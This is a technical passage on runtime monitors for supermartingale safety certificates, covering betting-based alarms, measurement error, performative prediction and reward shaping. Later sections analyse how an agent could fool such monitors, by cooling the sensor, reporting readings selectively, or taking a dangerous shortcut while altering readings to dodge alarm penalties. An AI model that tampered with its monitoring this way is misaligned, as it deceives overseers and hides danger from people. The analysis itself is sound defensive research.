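*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step, it moves 0.01 closer with probability 75 per cent and slips back 0.01 with probability 25 per cent. The potential is the distance to the target, so its drift is −0.005. It is valid for a required drift of −0.005, even though it rises on a quarter of all steps.

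If the ground becomes more slippery and the robot slips 35 per cent of the time, the drift becomes −0.003 and the condition fails. A single slip is only 1.4 times as likely on the slippery ground as on the normal ground, so it is weak evidence of which ground the robot is on. The monitor also cannot return the robot to the same position many times to measure the average there. It gets only one outcome from each state, so it has to combine outcomes from different states.

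Waiting for a striking run of slips does not help by itself, because such runs also occur on normal ground. The probability that the next five steps there are all slips is about 0.1 per cent, but a run of at least five still begins about once in 1,400 steps. Standard significance tests have the same problem. If the drift is exactly at its permitted limit and an engineer repeats such a test at the 5 per cent level after every step, the test will eventually reject the true hypothesis.

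### Betting against the potential

Cao and colleagues, in their preprint of October 2026, avoid this problem by treating the monitor as a gambler. The hypothesis under test is that V does not rise on average,

E[V_{t+1} | the past] ≤ V_t, for every t.

The monitor starts with a score of M_0 = 1, which stands for the gambler's capital. Before each step, it chooses a bet λ_t ≥ 0. After the step, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ_t·δ_{t+1}, where δ_{t+1} = V_{t+1} − V_t. A rise in V increases the score and a fall reduces it. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm level of 5 per cent. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses the same kind of game to test hypotheses about an average.

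The bet must not exceed 1/V_t. Since V cannot go below zero, it can fall by at most V_t, and this cap keeps the factor from becoming negative. Here are four steps with bets that respect the cap:

| Step | V before | Bet λ | V after | Increment δ | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
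| 4 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 1.30 | 1.81 |

The potential has doubled, but the score is far below 20.

To prove the false-alarm bound, suppose the hypothesis is true. At time t, the score M_t and the bet λ_t are already fixed, so the expected next score is

M_t·(1 + λ_t·E[δ_{t+1} | the past]) ≤ M_t,

because λ_t is not negative and the expected increment is not positive. The score is therefore a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds however the monitor chooses its bets and however long it runs.

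Both restrictions on the bet are necessary. If the monitor could choose λ after observing δ, it would bet only on rises, and its score would grow even when V moved up and down at random. If it could bet more than 1/V_t, the score could become negative. With V = 0.1 and λ = 40, a fall to zero multiplies the score by −3. Two such falls would multiply it by 9, which would look like strong evidence that V was rising.

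The proof doesn't require the system to follow one fixed law. Giacobbe and colleagues use this to prove a slightly stronger statement, that the probability of an alarm before the first real violation is at most α. The bound also covers a system that satisfies the drift condition for a thousand steps and then violates it.

### Testing for a required fall

The barrier condition is the hypothesis that V does not rise on average. To test the drift condition instead, the monitor bets on the adjusted increments described earlier, with ε added outside the target set C and b subtracted inside it. The proof is the same except for a small change to the cap on λ.

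Adding ε to each increment makes a large difference if the potential is bounded. Suppose a jammed vent holds the room exactly 8 degrees off target. V stays at 0.64, so every unadjusted increment is zero and the barrier test's score stays at 1. With ε = 0.0018, every adjusted increment is +0.0018. If λ is 1.5, the score grows by 0.27 per cent per step and reaches 20 after about 1,100 steps.

The required fall can also depend on the state, as Giacobbe and colleagues allow. Under the good policy, the drift at 8 degrees should be −0.1215. A monitor that tests for this fall multiplies its score by 1.18 at each step and detects the jammed vent after 18 steps.

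### What the cap on V does to the score

The simplest betting rule is to bet the maximum, λ_t = 1/V_t, at every step. Each factor is then V_{t+1}/V_t. When the monitor multiplies these factors together, the intermediate values cancel, leaving a score of

M_t = V_t/V_0.

Cao and colleagues call this direct monitoring because the score is the potential V divided by its starting value V_0. The monitor raises an alarm when V reaches V_0/α.

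If V never exceeds 1, this may be impossible. With V_0 = 0.1, the score can never exceed 1/0.1 = 10, so at α = 0.05 the monitor will never raise an alarm, even if the system becomes unsafe. In general, an alarm is possible only if V_0 ≤ α·V_max. For the room with V = min(1, x²/100), this means starting within 2.2 degrees of the target:

| Degrees off at the start | V_0 | Highest possible score | Alarm at (degrees off) |
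|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 25 | 8.9 |
| 3.2 | 0.10 | 10 | never |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | never |

A valid barrier certificate with V_0 = 0.1 allows up to a 10 per cent chance that V will reach 1. An alarm that sounds whenever V reaches 1 could therefore be false in up to 10 per cent of runs, which is more than the permitted 5 per cent.

A better betting rule only partly removes this limit. When V rises, any bet up to the cap of 1/V_t multiplies the score by at most V_{t+1}/V_t, so an uninterrupted climb from 0.1 to 1 raises the score at most tenfold. Reaching 20 takes more than one climb, without large losses in between. For example, if V rises from 0.1 to 0.5, falls back to 0.1 while the monitor places no bets, and rises to 0.5 again, the score can grow by a factor of 5 × 5 = 25.

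Knowing how far V can fall in one step helps much more. If physical limits prevent V from falling by more than 0.02 per step, the monitor can safely bet up to 50. At a bet of 50, a steady climb of 0.01 per step multiplies the score by 1.5 each time, and the monitor raises the alarm after eight steps, when V has risen from 0.1 to 0.18.

Giacobbe and colleagues apply this to their robot. If nothing is known about the dynamics, the monitor must allow for the distance falling to zero in one step. If each step is known to be 0.01 long, the monitor can bet so that each slip multiplies the score by 1.4 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.867. If the robot slips 35 per cent of the time, the score reaches 20 after about 120 steps at the average growth rate.

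### Choosing the bet from past increments

The best bet depends on how fast V is rising, which isn't known in advance. Cao and colleagues estimate the best bet from past increments, using a gambling rule that maximises the growth rate of capital. For a small bet λ, the logarithm of 1 + λδ is roughly λδ − λ²δ²/2. The total of this approximation over past increments is largest when λ = S/Q, where S is the sum of the increments and Q is the sum of their squares. The monitor bets S/Q, or zero if S is negative, capped at 1/V_t and at 100.

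With plain sums, the rule runs into the cancellation that affects every potential. The increments add up to

S_t = V_t − V_0,

so the monitor places no bets while V is below its starting value, however fast it is rising. Suppose V falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over 100 steps and then climbs at the same rate. The monitor would ignore the first 100 steps of the climb.

Plain sums have a second disadvantage when the potential is bounded. S never exceeds V_max, while Q keeps growing as long as there is noise, so the bets shrink towards zero and the monitor almost stops responding to changes in V. If V typically changes by 0.03 per step, Q is about 9 after 10,000 steps. With V_max = 1, no bet can then exceed 0.11, and a rise of 0.1 in V adds only about 1 per cent to the score.

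Cao and colleagues therefore discount old increments:

S_t = γS_{t−1} + δ_t and Q_t = γQ_{t−1} + δ_t².

With their value of γ = 0.92, an increment loses half its weight in about eight steps. In the example above, the monitor starts betting after nine steps of the climb, when V is 0.136. In their tests, reducing γ from 1 increased detection on both systems with invalid certificates. Below 0.9, detection stayed the same on one system and fell on the other, so the best memory length depends on the system. The false-alarm bound holds for every γ.

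A monitor may also lose most of its capital on unlucky bets before a violation begins. If its capital has dropped to 0.01, it must grow 2,000-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Giacobbe and colleagues reserve part of the starting capital to fund new bets at regular intervals. In one of their schemes, the first bet gets 61 per cent of the starting capital, the second 15 per cent and the tenth 0.6 per cent. The tenth must grow about 3,300-fold to raise an alarm by itself. Because capital grows exponentially during a violation, this takes less than three times as long as growing 20-fold.

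### The patience parameter

Many systems run for a known number of steps, K, as when a robot has a time limit. Cao and colleagues use this to vary the alarm threshold over the run. The threshold at step t is

a^{K−t}/α,

where a is the *patience parameter*. If a = 1, the threshold is constant. If a is greater than 1, it starts high and falls to 1/α at the end, so early alarms need stronger evidence. If a is less than 1, it starts low and rises.

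With K = 400 and α = 5 per cent, the patient setting has a = 1.01. The threshold starts near 1,100 and falls to 20. Since it is never below 20, every alarm in this setting would also have been an alarm under the constant threshold, so the false-alarm probability remains at most 5 per cent. For the first 200 steps, the bound is only 0.7 per cent. The high early threshold suits a drone that wobbles briefly after take-off, but it can delay detection of a real fault.

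In the impatient setting, the alarm threshold starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20. The average score, taken at the alarm or at the end of a run without one, is still at most 1. Since every alarm requires a score of at least 7.4, the false-alarm probability can be as high as 1/7.4, or about 13.6 per cent.

Cao and colleagues prove that no fixed schedule of thresholds avoids this drawback. If the threshold is h at some step, a fair score could stay at 1 until then, and then either jump to h with probability 1/h or drop to zero. If h is below 20, the false-alarm probability would exceed 5 per cent.

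### Alarm rates with valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues compared their adaptive bets with direct monitoring on three simulated systems. For each system, they drew 1,000 starting states and ran 1,000 simulations from each state, for up to 400 steps, with α = 5 per cent.

System 1 has one variable and the certificate x², which was proved valid by hand. System 2 is an oscillator with two variables and a valid polynomial certificate. In a modified version, an extra disturbance begins at step 100 and makes that certificate invalid. System 3 has a neural network controller and a neural network certificate that was invalid from the start because training on samples left errors in it.

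In the table, "share" is the percentage of starting states whose alarm rate exceeded the theoretical limit for a valid certificate. That limit is 13.6 per cent for the impatient setting and 5 per cent for the others. "Highest" is the highest alarm rate for any starting state.

| System | Threshold | Direct: share | Direct: highest | Adaptive: share | Adaptive: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, valid | impatient | 0% | 11.4% | 0% | 3.5% |
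| 1, valid | constant | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 1, valid | patient | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2, valid | all three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, disturbed | impatient | 18.1% | 100% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| 2, disturbed | constant | 18.1% | 100% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| 2, disturbed | patient | 17.9% | 100% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| 3, invalid | impatient | 28.4% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 99.8% |
| 3, invalid | constant | 24.0% | 69.4% | 79.0% | 96.3% |
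| 3, invalid | patient | 23.8% | 69.4% | 78.4% | 95.1% |

With valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below its limit for every starting state. Direct monitoring had an alarm rate of 4.8 per cent, very close to the limit, so the bound is not always overly cautious. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) likewise describes Ville's inequality as quite tight in practice. The small gap between the alarm rate and the limit comes partly from scores that jump past the threshold instead of landing on it.

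With invalid certificates, direct monitoring worked very well from a few starting states and badly from most. On the disturbed System 2, it raised an alarm in every run with a starting potential V_0 of 0.001, because V then only had to reach 0.02. It seldom raised an alarm when V_0 was larger. Adaptive betting worked from a much wider range of starting states, partly because it stops betting while V falls. Cao and colleagues also tried fixed bets and averaged the resulting scores. These monitors exceeded the limit for at most 22.4 per cent of starting states in the patient setting.

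The disturbed System 2 also shows that an alarm does not always mean the system will become unsafe. The adaptive monitor with the patient threshold raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, but the system never left the safe set. On System 3, the alarm rate was similar, and 43 per cent of runs became unsafe.

### What silence means

On each of the same two systems, the monitor missed an invalid certificate in 53 per cent of runs, raising no alarm within 400 steps. On System 3, the evidence typically took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, so a run of 100 steps produced no alarms. In a test with a robot arm, some faults carried the arm out of its permitted area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

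The value α limits false alarms but not misses. Suppose an engineer thinks a certificate is equally likely to be valid or as faulty as these two. After an alarm, the probability that it is faulty is at least 90 per cent. After 400 steps without an alarm, the probability that it is valid has risen only from 50 to about 65 per cent.

No general limit on misses is possible, because a violation can be arbitrarily small or confined to states that the system hasn't visited. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a limit for violations that are large and persistent. They scale each adjusted increment by the largest possible loss, so that it is never below −1, and assume that it is never above 1 either. If its mean is at least η at every step, a monitor that bets its whole capital at a suitable constant rate raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − p within

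(8/η²)·ln(1/(αp))

steps, if its score is 1 when the violation begins. A violation half as large therefore takes four times as long to detect. With α and p both at 5 per cent, the formula gives about 33,000 steps for η = 0.038 and 520,000 for η = 0.0096.

These values are close to the average violations in one of their experiments, which weakened a standard controller for a linear system. They ran each setting 50 times with three ways of choosing bets. The uniform method gives all past increments equal weight, the temporal method favours recent ones, and the spatial method favours those that began near the current state:

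| Setting | Steps with a violation | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear system, 5% weaker control | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear system, 20% weaker control | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

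When the control was 5 per cent weaker, the condition failed at every step, yet each monitor missed the failure in more than half of the runs. When the control was 20 per cent weaker, all three monitors detected the fault in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 steps. The formula therefore overestimates the detection time, but small violations do take much longer to find.

In the building, the condition failed in some regions of the state space but held on average over the whole run. The potential rose too little overall for the uniform and temporal monitors to bet on. The spatial monitor bet more when the system returned to a region where the potential had risen before. This works only if the system returns to similar states and the state has few enough variables for distance between states to be useful.

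### Keeping the policy and the potential fixed

Cao and colleagues allow the policy and the potential to change only between episodes. Their proof uses the fixed policy and the fixed potential for different purposes.

The potential has to stay fixed because each increment compares two of its values. In the earlier two-policy example, replacing V₂ with V₁ at state (0, 2) raises the value from 4 to 20. A monitor that kept running through the replacement would count an increase of 16 even though the state had not changed.

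If V is a common potential for all the policies the agent uses, the false-alarm bound still holds when the agent changes its policy during an episode, because the proof requires only that the expected increment, given the past, is never positive. If V is valid only for the old policy, learning may break this condition, and an alarm is then correct. But the alarm doesn't show whether the learning or a change in the environment caused the violation. An agent that learns at every step never has a fixed policy, so without a common potential the condition may not hold during any part of the run.

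### Checking the predictive model instead

A certificate can fail because the model behind it no longer matches the real system. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the model directly. ("Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes.) At each step, the model predicts a probability for every possible next state. The monitor then observes the next state and computes a penalty, such as the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The monitor also reports an interval for the average expected penalty so far. With probability at least 1 − α, the interval contains that average at every step of the run.

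If the robot's model correctly predicts a 25 per cent chance of slipping, its expected Brier score is 0.375. If the robot actually slips 35 per cent of the time, the expected score is 0.475. After 1,000 steps, the interval extends about 0.08 to either side of the observed average, which is usually narrow enough to tell these values apart. The betting monitor needed about 120 steps to detect the same fault, because it tests a single inequality and can concentrate its bets on it.

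The score also depends on how random the system is. Even a perfect model would score 0.455 on the slippery ground, so a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Henzinger and colleagues also built a monitor that compares two models on the same observations, and it could often identify the better one after a few hundred steps. Another version lets the user give more weight to important transitions, such as leaving a set of states that should be inescapable under the model.

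A model monitor needs no potential and can reveal a mismatch before it affects safety, but it also reports errors that don't matter. If the robot slipped less often than the model predicts, the Brier score would show that the model is wrong. The distance to the target would fall faster than required, though, so a monitor of the potential would correctly raise no alarm.

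## When the agent influences the observations the potential reads

The monitors described so far compute V from the state. A real monitor can compute it only from readings, and an agent can change a reading without changing the condition it measures. The computed value of V may then fall as required while the system moves towards danger.

### Observation error

Suppose the cooling agent's actions also cool the thermometer by up to 2 degrees. If x is the room's true deviation from target, the measured deviation y is between x − 2 and x. The monitor computes V(y), but the guarantees in earlier sections concern V(x). When the reading is within 1 degree of target, the room may be anywhere from 1 degree too cold to 3 degrees too warm, so we can conclude only that the true deviation is at most 3 degrees.

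Changes in V can be even more misleading. Suppose the room is stuck 9 degrees above target, and the agent starts cooling the thermometer between two readings. V(y) falls from 0.81 to 0.49, about twice the fall that the good policy should produce at this temperature, while V(x) stays at 0.81.

If every reading is within e of the true value and V changes by at most L per unit of error, each computed potential is within Le of the true one. An increment is the difference between two computed potentials, so it can be wrong by up to 2Le. If the measured fall is smaller than 2Le, the true potential may have risen, so meeting a drift margin below 2Le does not guarantee that the true potential fell on that step. For V = x²/100 within 10 degrees of the target, L is 0.2. The margin of 0.0018 in the cooling example exceeds 2Le only if e is below 0.0045 degrees, and ordinary thermometers are far less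 accurate than that.

Comparing readings further apart makes a slow fall easier to detect, because the errors in successive increments cancel. Over n steps the measured change is V(y_n) − V(y_0), which is still wrong by at most 2Le. With e = 0.1, 2Le is 0.04, and a true fall of 0.0018 per step adds up to more than this after 23 steps. This works only where V starts well above 0.04, since a potential of 0.01 cannot fall by 0.04.

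The cancellation does not correct the monitor's test of whether a step began inside the target set C. If the room stays 2.5 degrees too warm and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too cold, every reading is 0.5 degrees above target. The monitor then treats every step as starting inside C and never requires V to fall. When the readings satisfy the drift condition, the time-share bound therefore limits only the time the room spends more than 3 degrees off target.

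### Histories that look the same

A monitor's verdict is a function of its readings, so it must be the same for a safe history and an unsafe history that produce the same readings. Distinguishing the two requires a reading that differs between them, which a better potential or a larger neural network cannot supply.

For a random system, the limit applies to probabilities. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm with probability at most α when the system is safe. If the readings have exactly the same distribution when the system is unsafe, the monitor detects the danger with probability at most α. If the two distributions differ, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The detection probability is then at most

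α + δ.

If α is 5 per cent and δ is 10 per cent, no monitor of these readings can detect the danger more than 15 per cent of the time.

### Detectability

A single reading may leave the state ambiguous even though a long sequence of readings does not. Sontag and Wang gave a precise condition for this in *Output-to-State Stability and Detectability of Nonlinear Systems* (1997). In discrete time, it requires that

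|x_t| ≤ β(|x_0|, t) + γ(largest |y| so far),

where β shrinks to zero as t grows, and γ is zero at zero and increases from there. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, small readings imply a small state.

Suppose that a machine behind a wall has an excess temperature z, and the thermometer reads only x, the deviation of the room. Without noise, there are three cases to compare:

- If z' = 0.5z and z does not affect the room, the excess heat halves at every step. Less than a thousandth remains after 10 steps, so the system is detectable even though no reading ever reveals z.
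- If z' = 1.05z and z does not affect the room, the readings can stay at zero while the machine overheats. The system is not detectable.
- If z' = 1.05z and x' = 0.9x + 0.1z, the monitor can recover z from two readings, since z = 10(x' − 0.9x). If no reading exceeds r, then z never exceeds 19r.

Sontag and Wang also characterised the condition by a potential whose drift is at most −a(|x|) + s(|y|), where a and s are increasing functions that are zero at zero. This resembles the drift condition, except that the permitted rise depends on the reading y. Summing over T steps bounds the total of a(|x_t|) by V_0 plus the total of s(|y_t|), so if the readings stay small, the state x must be small on average.

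When the agent can influence the sensor, the bound needs another term for the size of that influence. Sontag and Wang treat a version with inputs. For example, if the agent can cool a thermometer by at most 2 degrees, the reading still gives a useful bound on the room's temperature. If the agent can cool it without limit, the reading can stay at zero while the room keeps getting hotter, so the reading gives no bound.

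### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) considered robots that estimate their state with a learned model, for instance from camera images. Their controller must satisfy the barrier condition at the estimated state with an extra margin that covers the worst possible error. Part of this margin grows with the strength of the control action, because an error in the estimated state also makes the action's effect uncertain, and more so for stronger actions.

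In the room example, the simplest version of this idea assumes that the true temperature could be up to 2 degrees above the reading. A measured deviation below 8 degrees then guarantees that the room is less than 10 degrees too warm. But the rule is nearly useless for confirming that the room is in the target set. If the measured deviation is y, the true deviation lies between y and y + 2, so only a measurement of exactly −1 guarantees that the room is within 1 degree of its target. In other systems, the margin may be so wide that no action satisfies the condition.

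The error bound also has to hold for every policy the agent may learn. An engineer who measures e under the approved policy may find an error of 0.1 degrees, but that figure is wrong for a later policy that blows the cold air over the thermometer.

### What the statistical test keeps

The evidence process, the running score that justifies an alarm, uses only the sequence of potentials that the monitor receives. The proof by Cao and colleagues assumes that these potentials are computed from the true state, but it also holds for V(y), the potential computed from the observation y. If the observed potential is not expected to rise, given the past, the probability of an alarm is at most α, however the agent produces the readings.

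However, the result now applies only to the readings. An agent that keeps V(y) flat while V(x) rises satisfies the hypothesis under test, so the monitor raises an alarm with probability at most α. An alarm may also be correct for the readings but false for the room, for example if the agent stops cooling the thermometer and the reading climbs by 2 degrees. As Cao and colleagues note, even a monitor that reads the true state can fail to raise an alarm during a dangerous run if the data are consistent with the barrier condition.

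An agent might also select readings instead of altering them. Suppose it sees each true potential and decides whether to report it to the monitor. If the true potential does not rise on average, this selection cannot raise the false-alarm probability above α. Consider a second score that is updated with every true potential and keeps the monitor's latest bet until the next report. This second score is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, and it equals the monitor's score at every report. The monitor's score can therefore reach 1/α only if the second score does, which has probability at most α. The argument assumes that the monitor never bets more than 1/V and that the agent decides on each potential before seeing later ones.

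Selective reporting can leave a monitor unable to detect danger. If the agent reports a potential only when it is no higher than the last one it reported, the monitor's score never rises. The monitor can counter this by treating every missing reading as V_max, but then a loose cable can also cause an alarm.

### Data that respond to the deployed model

An agent can shape its observations without tampering with its sensors, because people and other systems react to what it does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictive models that change the data on which they are later retrained. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

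Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data once that model is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ), where θ is the previous model. The result depends on three constants, whose symbols have new meanings here:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. (The distance between distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.)
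- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining once multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single *performatively stable* model, which is the best model for the data it produces. With a factor of 0.6, the distance to the stable model falls to at most 36 per cent of its starting value after two rounds and 0.6 per cent after ten. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, the corresponding theorem requires a factor below 0.5 and guarantees convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable model.

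The distance to the stable model is thus a Lyapunov function for the retraining process, but it may measure progress towards a bad outcome. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, gave an example with the loss

−βθz + γθ²/2,

where the data point z always equals εθ. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.6, and restrict θ to values between −1 and 1. Retraining then multiplies θ by 0.6. Starting from θ = 1, this gives:

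| Retraining | θ | Loss on the previous model's data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | – | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.180 | −0.036 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.065 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 0.216 | −0.023 | −0.005 |

Each new model outperforms the old one on the old model's data, but deploying it changes the data, and it then does worse than the old model did. The loss after deployment is −0.1θ², so the stable model at θ = 0 has the highest loss of all possible models, and retraining moves straight towards this worst model. A monitor that tracks the distance to the stable model would record a 40 per cent fall with each retraining.

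Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies within a certain distance of every optimal one. In this example that distance is 1.2, which is uninformative because every permitted model is within 1 of zero. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, explains that the comparison fits because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model, even when another model would produce better results.

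### When no stable model exists

Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a machine will fail, and a crew services every machine whose predicted chance is at least one half. Serviced machines never fail and the others always do. If the model predicts 1, no machine fails, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. Then every machine fails, and retraining changes the prediction back to 1. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show why they need the data to respond smoothly to changes in the model.

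Sharp responses are common, because many institutions act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for extra support. They avoid the problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. In the machine example, the learner could use two models equally often, one predicting slightly less than one half and the other slightly more. Half of the machines then fail, and no single prediction does better than one half on the resulting data.

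Farina and Perdomo proved that such a stable mixture always exists, however people respond to the predictions. The learner can find one with any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. After T rounds, a random choice among the T models produced is stable to within the total regret divided by T. By contrast, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ exceeds 1. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to turn a stable mixture into a single stable model when εβ/γ is small and the loss is well-behaved.

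The machine example also shows that stability has little to do with safety. Under the stable mixture, half of the machines fail. A model that always predicts failure would prevent every failure, but its predictions would always be wrong, so retraining would replace it immediately.

### Environments that respond to a policy

In *performative reinforcement learning*, the environment's rewards and transition probabilities depend on the agent's policy. A recommender system, for instance, changes what its users like. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates.

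*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) found that random mixtures are less helpful in reinforcement learning than in prediction. A mixture can always be *locally* stable, meaning that no small change to it brings a first-order improvement, but a large change may still bring a large improvement.

Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages that the agent must survive. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 carries a risk at each stage; in environment B, the roles are reversed. The environment responds to each policy by becoming the one in which that policy does worse. Suppose the chain has 10 stages and the risky action fails 20 per cent of the time. An agent that mixes two nearly identical policies, each choosing its actions almost evenly at random, can face A and B equally often. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage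 and a 35 per cent chance of surviving the whole chain. A slight preference for action 1 would help in A and do equal harm in B, so the mixture is locally stable. But an agent that always chose action 1 would be certain to survive in A and have an 11 per cent chance in B, or 55 per cent on average. Mandal proved that, for a chain like this one, every mixture leaves a gap of at least one sixteenth of the largest achievable value.

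Stronger results need a limit on how much the policy can change the environment. If the transition probabilities always stay within ε_P of some fixed reference, Mandal's algorithm brings the gap down to a floor of

γε_P/(1 − γ)³,

where γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the floor is 900ε_P and the largest possible value of any policy is 10, so the result is informative only if ε_P is below about 1.1 per cent. Mandal calls a floor of this kind unavoidable. The supporting theorem, however, covers only learners that have seen a limited number of trajectories, and does not rule out a smaller gap with more data.

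*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that seeks the optimal policy instead of a stable one, since the two can differ by a constant amount. The algorithm estimates how the total reward changes when the policy changes slightly and the environment responds. It reaches the optimum in polynomial time if a term that encourages varied behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response, and if the environment responds smoothly, which excludes Mandal's chain. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several agents that learn at once. Under an assumption of limited sensitivity, the agents approach a stable equilibrium, with an additional error that depends on how strongly the environment responds.

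All of these guarantees concern loss or reward. To show that the system is also safe, an engineer needs a potential that measures danger independently of the quantity the agent optimises.

### Penalising alarms

An engineer may want to train the agent to avoid alarms by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each one. Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns 3 extra points per episode and sets off the alarm 80 per cent of the time. Safe behaviour sets it off 5 per cent of the time, and the penalty is 10. Suppose also that the agent can spend 1 point to alter the readings so that the shortcut looks like safe behaviour. The expected effects on the reward are:

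| Behaviour | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.5 | −5 |
| Shortcut, accurate readings | −5 | −77 |
| Shortcut, altered readings | +1.5 | −3 |

The penalty makes the shortcut unattractive if the agent leaves the readings alone, but the best policy is to take the shortcut and alter the readings. Safe behaviour and this disguised shortcut set off the alarm equally often, so the disguised shortcut scores 2 points more than safe behaviour however large the penalty is.

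### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of extra reward that does not change which policy is best. For a potential V that should fall, it gives the agent

F_t = V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1})

at each step, where s_t is the state and γ is the discount factor. The total over T steps, with the reward at step t discounted by γᵗ, is

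V(s_0) − γV(s_1) + γV(s_1) − γ²V(s_2) + … = V(s_0) − γᵀV(s_T).

Every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If V never exceeds V_max, the last term is at most γᵀV_max, which tends to zero as T grows. Over an endless run, every policy therefore receives the same extra total, V(s_0), so their ranking does not change.

For example, a room that starts 8 degrees above its target has V = 0.64. With γ = 0.99, if the agent cools the room to its target in one step, it receives 0.64 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it leaves the room 8 degrees too warm forever, it receives 0.0064 at every step, and the discounted sum is also 0.64.

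The result can fail if V is unbounded. If V grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, every F_t is zero and so is the total. A policy that makes V grow this way would then receive less extra reward than one that keeps V bounded, which could change which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also notes that the leftover term may not vanish when the potential is unbounded.

If training episodes end after a fixed number of steps, even a bounded potential leaves a term, −γᵀV(s_T), that depends on the final state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this term may change the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, lowering the final potential from 0.64 to 0 adds 0.23 to the return, whether the agent cools the room or only the thermometer. The usual remedy, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*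 (2026) describes, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

The cancellation doesn't depend on what V measures. If the program computes V from readings, the total over an endless run is V(y_0) whatever the later readings are, so the agent gains nothing in the long run by altering readings after the first one. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same cancellation argument for potentials that depend on the whole history of states.

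Small changes to the formula can destroy this property. Suppose the agent is rewarded whenever V falls but not penalized when it rises. An agent that raises V from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers it again, once every six steps, collects 0.3 points per cycle. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 5 points, so the agent gains reward by creating danger and then removing it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) compares the two rules on repeated cycles. One-sided rewards accumulate from cycle to cycle, while the full potential terms sum to at most about 0.06 over a six-step cycle. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lack the potential form.

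They also proved that no other extra reward for transitions between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. Shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot make a fully trained agent prefer a safer policy. A penalty can, but it also rewards the agent for improving the readings without acting more safely.

### Tampering and hidden incentives

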